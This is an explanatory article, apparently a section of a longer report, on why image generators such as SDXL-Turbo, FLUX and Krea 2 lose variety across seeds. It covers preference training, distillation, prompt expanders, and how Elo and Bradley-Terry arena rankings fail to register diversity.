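The study also tested three models that take an image as well as text. High recall again went with little variety between seeds in PerCo, which compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. PerCo had the highest recall of the three and the least variety between images made from the same input. Its reconstructions of thousands of different photographs cover a wide range, but ten reconstructions of one photograph look almost the same.

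Another test used prompts naming one of 27 everyday objects and one of six world regions, as in "a car in Africa". Newer models produced less varied images for every region. The gaps between regions were smaller in consistency but larger in realism. SDXL-Turbo drew the requested object most reliably, so the paper's summary overstates the results when it describes the oldest model as tending to do better on every measure in this test.

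Astolfi and colleagues conclude that no model is best, and that someone who needs variety may be better off with an older one. That was sound advice in 2024, but four closely related models are weak evidence of a trend. The researchers also couldn't test the effect of data filtering, because most developers keep their filtering methods secret.

There is less evidence on later models, but it supports the same conclusion. In OneIG-Bench's 2025 comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored highest on diversity and GPT-4o scored lowest. Harrington and colleagues found that FLUX.1 schnell, another distilled model, still produced repetitive images with detailed prompts averaging 67 words. Longer prompts evidently don't solve the problem, although detailed prompts also leave less room for images to differ.

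### Krea and the "AI look"

Some developers now advertise the variety of their models' images. The most outspoken is Krea, which sells image-making tools and trains its own models. Krea says that competing models flatten many styles toward a generic look. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but it has also explained in some detail how it thinks this happens.

In 2025 Krea and Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX, released the model FLUX.1 Krea. *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Weights & Biases' summary of Krea's account, says that researchers had concentrated on how well models follow prompts and on scores such as FID and CLIP, which often miss aesthetic nuance. It also says that the effort to make models more capable had made their images more predictable.

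Krea's remedy was to narrow the model on purpose. A pre-trained model can make many kinds of image but can't reliably make good ones. *FLUX 1 Krea*, a web page retelling the company's argument, says mode collapse "comes in handy" here because post-training biases the model toward the images its developers consider ideal. Krea wanted to start from a raw model because many open models had already had so much post-training that they were hard to reshape.

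Krea also argued against pooling people's tastes. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's work, reports that mixing different aesthetic preferences led to simple symmetrical compositions, soft textures and uniform colours. Krea therefore recommended choosing one clear artistic direction. It also found that fewer than a million excellent images were enough for large gains in post-training.

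Here, pooling produces a compromise that is nobody's favourite, whereas in the living-room example it led the generator to produce the majority's favourite. Suppose half of users give bold colours a score of 2 and muted film tones 0, the other half do the reverse, and everyone gives a bland picture 1.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the bland picture would win 54 percent of all choices against either a bold or a muted one, so a generator trained on the pooled choices would produce the bland picture. If the bland picture scored only 0.8, it would win 46 percent of the time, and the generator would produce a bold or muted picture instead. Krea's explanation is therefore plausible where people's second choices overlap, but pooling doesn't always lead to blandness.

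Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea* (2025) calls the model "opinionated" and also says it was trained to make more diverse images. These claims are compatible, but they describe different kinds of variety. A model with an unusual house style adds to the range of styles available across all models, but someone who uses only that model may still get much the same picture from every seed.

### Krea 2, stage by stage

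By June 2026, Krea had moved from one strong taste to a broad range of styles. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues say that many image generators have converged on a few default styles, which suits production work but not exploration. They trained a new model from scratch to let users search across styles and moods. The report describes what they did at each stage but mostly does not measure the effect on variety.

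They chose most of the pre-training data without the usual aesthetic filters, because such filters may reject deliberate blur or softness as poor quality. At higher resolutions they did use quality and aesthetic scores, but only to remove extremely poor images. They excluded AI-generated images altogether. They found that even a small proportion biased the model's output, because synthetic images are easier to learn.

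The next stage, called midtraining, used sources chosen for their range of styles. A program sorted the images into clusters and sampled from them so that common subjects didn't crowd out rare ones. The team then checked the captions against about five million concepts from Wikipedia and gave priority to images of rare concepts.

The team then deliberately narrowed the model. They fine-tuned it on a small set of attractive, hand-picked images, which also reduced excessive saturation, and then trained it on pairs of better and worse images with a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO had often made both images in a pair less likely, at different rates, which pushed the model away from what it had learned in pre-training and eventually produced visible artifacts. The variant adds a term to limit that drift.

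The last main stage was reinforcement learning with four rewards: general aesthetics, match to the prompt, legible text and freedom from structural errors such as extra fingers. All four score single images. The team protected variety indirectly, by using prompts that covered many styles and subjects. They also gave less weight to prompts whose images got nearly equal rewards, which saves computing and avoids some cases in which GRPO magnifies trivial differences.

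The report's clearest evidence of collapse comes from Krea 2's prompt expander, a language model that turns a short request into a detailed description before it reaches the image model. The team trained the expander with rewards for image quality and faithfulness to the request. Lee, Millon and colleagues warn that an expander trained this way can learn "a single safe, high-reward house style". To counter this, they added a reward for visual differences among the images made from a group of expanded prompts. When they reduced that reward during training, variety quickly collapsed once its weight became too small, so they kept it active throughout.

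This is unusually direct testimony from a developer, though the report gives no figures for the collapse. The account fits the mathematics, because the pull toward one style returned as soon as little opposed it. The report also shows that a product can lose variety without any change to its image model. If the expander adds warm evening light to every request, the images will look alike even if the image model can produce varied ones.

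Krea 3, released in October 2026, doesn't continue this experiment. Krea says its technical report covers an image-to-image model for editing, so the report has little bearing on how much images vary when a user supplies only text.

### Why released models can't isolate preference training

At least six other things could make a released model's images more alike.

| Possible cause | How it could reduce variety | Evidence |
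|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Pushes images harder toward the prompt | Diversity fell in most of Astolfi and colleagues' tests |
| Distillation | The fast model learns only part of the original's range | SDXL-Turbo was much less varied than SDXL |
| Data filtering | Removes unusual styles before training | The LAION aesthetic predictor gave no abstract painting a high score |
| AI-generated training images | The model picks up their common look | Krea's experience, without published figures |
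| Fine-tuning on chosen images | Moves the model toward its developers' taste | The stated purpose of this stage in Krea 2 |
| Prompt rewriting | Adds the same details to different requests | Collapse in Krea 2's prompt expander |

A new release usually changes several of these at once, and even two versions of one model may differ in more than one way. Krea published Krea 2 in two forms, Raw and Turbo. It calls Raw diverse and malleable and attributes this to the lack of distillation. But Krea's model card shows that Turbo has had post-training as well as distillation, so if Turbo is less varied, either could be responsible. Separating their effects would require the version from after reinforcement learning and before distillation.

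The comparison between SDXL and SDXL-Turbo is more useful because SDXL-Turbo was distilled from SDXL. Astolfi and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the GAN-style training used in distillation, which can explain it without preference training. Critics who treat the sameness of fast models as proof that preference scores cause collapse overlook this strong alternative.

An add-on for Krea 2 Turbo suggests that some of the lost variety can be recovered with little training. *krea2 turbo sda* is a small set of extra weights meant to make images from different seeds vary more. An outside developer trained it on 109 images for about two hours on one graphics card. Such limited training is unlikely to have taught the model many new compositions, so Turbo could probably already produce the more varied ones but rarely did. The developer warns that the add-on makes the model less stable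 and may cause more errors in anatomy, such as malformed limbs.

Prompt rewriting is especially hard to rule out in commercial models, which may not show users the rewritten text. Rewriting can make the images more varied or less. For example, a rewriter could turn "a doctor" into a description of a different person each time, which would make an image model that produces little variety on its own look varied.

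### How arenas rank models

An arena is a website where people see images from two unnamed models for the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. Many arenas report Elo ratings. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each vote, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales the change. If $K$ is 32 and the models start with equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An upset changes the ratings more than an expected result does.

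With this method, the same votes can give different ratings if they arrive in a different order, and recent votes count for more. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but not for a model that never changes. Some arenas have therefore switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes at once. A score gap of 1 in a preference predictor corresponds to 174 Elo points.

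Developers feature arena rankings in their announcements. On 3 December 2026, Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) reported that the new model had risen 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in third-party Elo rankings and had passed Google's Nano Banana 2.1. A change in rank doesn't show how many more votes a model would win, because only a few points can separate closely matched models. Rankings also change quickly. Lee, Millon and colleagues reported that Krea 2 ranked second among models from independent laboratories on the testing company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, while Krea's page for the released weights lists it as first.

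Some developers run their own comparisons instead. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that this small open model ranked first in text-to-image generation in the company's internal evaluations, ahead of larger open models. Such results are weaker evidence than those from a public arena, because the company chooses the prompts and the competing models.

### What a vote between two images leaves out

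If each model shows one image, a voter can't tell whether another seed would produce something different. Suppose a model produces three different kitchens equally often, and they beat a rival's image 60, 50 and 40 percent of the time. The model wins half its votes. If it produces only the first kitchen, it wins 60 percent and its rating rises by about 70 Elo points relative to the rival. This is an improvement for a user who wants only one image.

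Arenas can detect some losses of requested variety, because a voter can see the mistake when the prompt asks for a Rococo painting and the model returns a glossy photograph. Arenas are also open to other biases that affect single images, such as the preference for attractive faces that changed the simulated leaderboard described earlier. A voter who judges many pairs might tire of a familiar look and start voting against it, but would still see only one of a model's kitchens at a time.

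The same gap can then affect training, because a predictor trained on arena votes, like the one Ban and colleagues used, can learn which kitchen people prefer but not whether they would want to see that kitchen four times.

### When voters see several images

Showing people sets of images helps measure diversity only if they are asked about the set. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) introduces an arena that shows visitors up to four images from each of two models. The prompts, in English or German, ask for people in 151 occupations. Visitors voted separately on image quality, match to the prompt and "bias", meaning how the mix of gender and ethnicity compared with what they would expect in society. The five models date from around 2024.

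The table gives the Bradley-Terry ratings from the English votes, on the Elo scale, and, for the English prompts, the share of faces that an automatic classifier labelled White.

| Model | Image quality | Mix of people | Faces labelled White |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1189 | 954 | 87% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 1075 | 1061 | 70% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 990 | 1033 | 68% |
| Playground v2.5 | 942 | 902 | 91% |
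| DALL-E 3 | 804 | 1050 | 43% |

The ratings imply that FLUX.1-dev would beat DALL-E 3 in 90 percent of votes on quality, but that DALL-E 3 would win 63 percent of votes on the mix of people. The two models with the highest shares of White faces had the lowest ratings for the mix of people, so voters apparently noticed the difference when asked about it. The same voters, looking at the same sets, still put FLUX.1-dev first for quality. The problem would therefore not have shown up in an arena where people voted only on quality, even with four images on the screen.

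There were only 251 English contests, or about 25 for each pair of models, so small differences mean little. The mix-of-people rating also does not measure other kinds of variety, such as composition or lighting. DALL-E 3 automatically rewrites prompts, which might account for part of its more varied mix of people. Klassert and colleagues link the rewriting to how well DALL-E 3 matched German prompts, but they did not test whether it changed who appeared in the images.

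In the noise-optimisation experiments, Harrington and colleagues also asked people to compare sets of four SDXL-Turbo images optimised for different measures of diversity. People preferred sets optimised for the Vendi score or a similar measure of the whole set over those optimised for average distance between pairs. This fits the weakness of average distance described earlier and is useful when choosing a diversity reward. However, all the sets had been optimised for variety, so the result doesn't show that people would choose a varied set over a uniform one.

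In the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Jena and colleagues, people asked to judge diversity could see the difference between models. Their answers don't show how much single-image quality people would give up for variety when choosing images for their own use.

### Sameness across users

A user who needs one picture may never notice that a model repeats itself, but many such users could produce work that looks alike. In the earlier example with three kinds of kitchen, two people who each typed "a kitchen" would get the same kind 38 percent of the time before training. After training with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, each person might like their own picture slightly more, but the two would get the same kind 65 percent of the time.

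The calculation assumes that everyone types the same prompt and keeps the first image. Real users write different prompts, reject images and edit the ones they keep, which could restore variety. A shared prompt expander could remove some of that variety by turning different requests into similar descriptions. Tests of a model alone therefore can't show how alike its users' finished work will be, because that also depends on how much effort users put into moving away from the model's default output.

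### Users who want one reliable image

Many people don't want to explore. A shop that needs pictures of 5,000 shoes on a white background would regard a surprising composition as a fault. *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes the model as practical for work that needs consistent, repeatable results, and Krea promises that it "changes only what you ask". Black Forest Labs recommends FLUX 3.1 for product catalogues and for keeping characters the same across a storyboard. Krea built an earlier model for exploration and Krea 3 for repeatable editing, which suggests that it sees substantial demand for both.

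More variety can also mean more bad images. The add-on for Krea 2 Turbo comes with a warning about anatomy, and the developer of bigASP, an independent image model, makes the same point in the discussion thread *Recurring bigasp flesh monstrosities*. He argues that careful post-training can make a model more reliable while limiting the loss of creativity, and cites Krea 2 as a good example. He had also released the pre-trained version of his own model so that others could make a different trade-off.

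The case for reliability is strong, but it supports narrow defaults better than it supports collapse. The shop wants the same shoe in every picture because it supplied the shoe, but a person who asks for "a kitchen" may not want the same kitchen from every seed. Collapse is also harder for users to work around than variety. Someone who likes an image can keep it or reproduce it with the same prompt and seed, but someone who dislikes a collapsed model's only kitchen can't get a different one by changing the seed. Reusing a seed won't keep a character the same across prompts, though, so users who need that consistency still depend on reference images or a specially trained model.

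Lee (2026), in *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration*, asks what a generator should optimise when users are still discovering what they want. A preference score does not settle this, because people can only give one to an image that already exists. Developers can respond by offering more than one version of a model. Krea released Raw and Turbo, and Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein as a base model for fine-tuning and a distilled model for speed. This helps people who can run and adapt a model themselves, but most users of a commercial app get the version its developer has chosen as the default.
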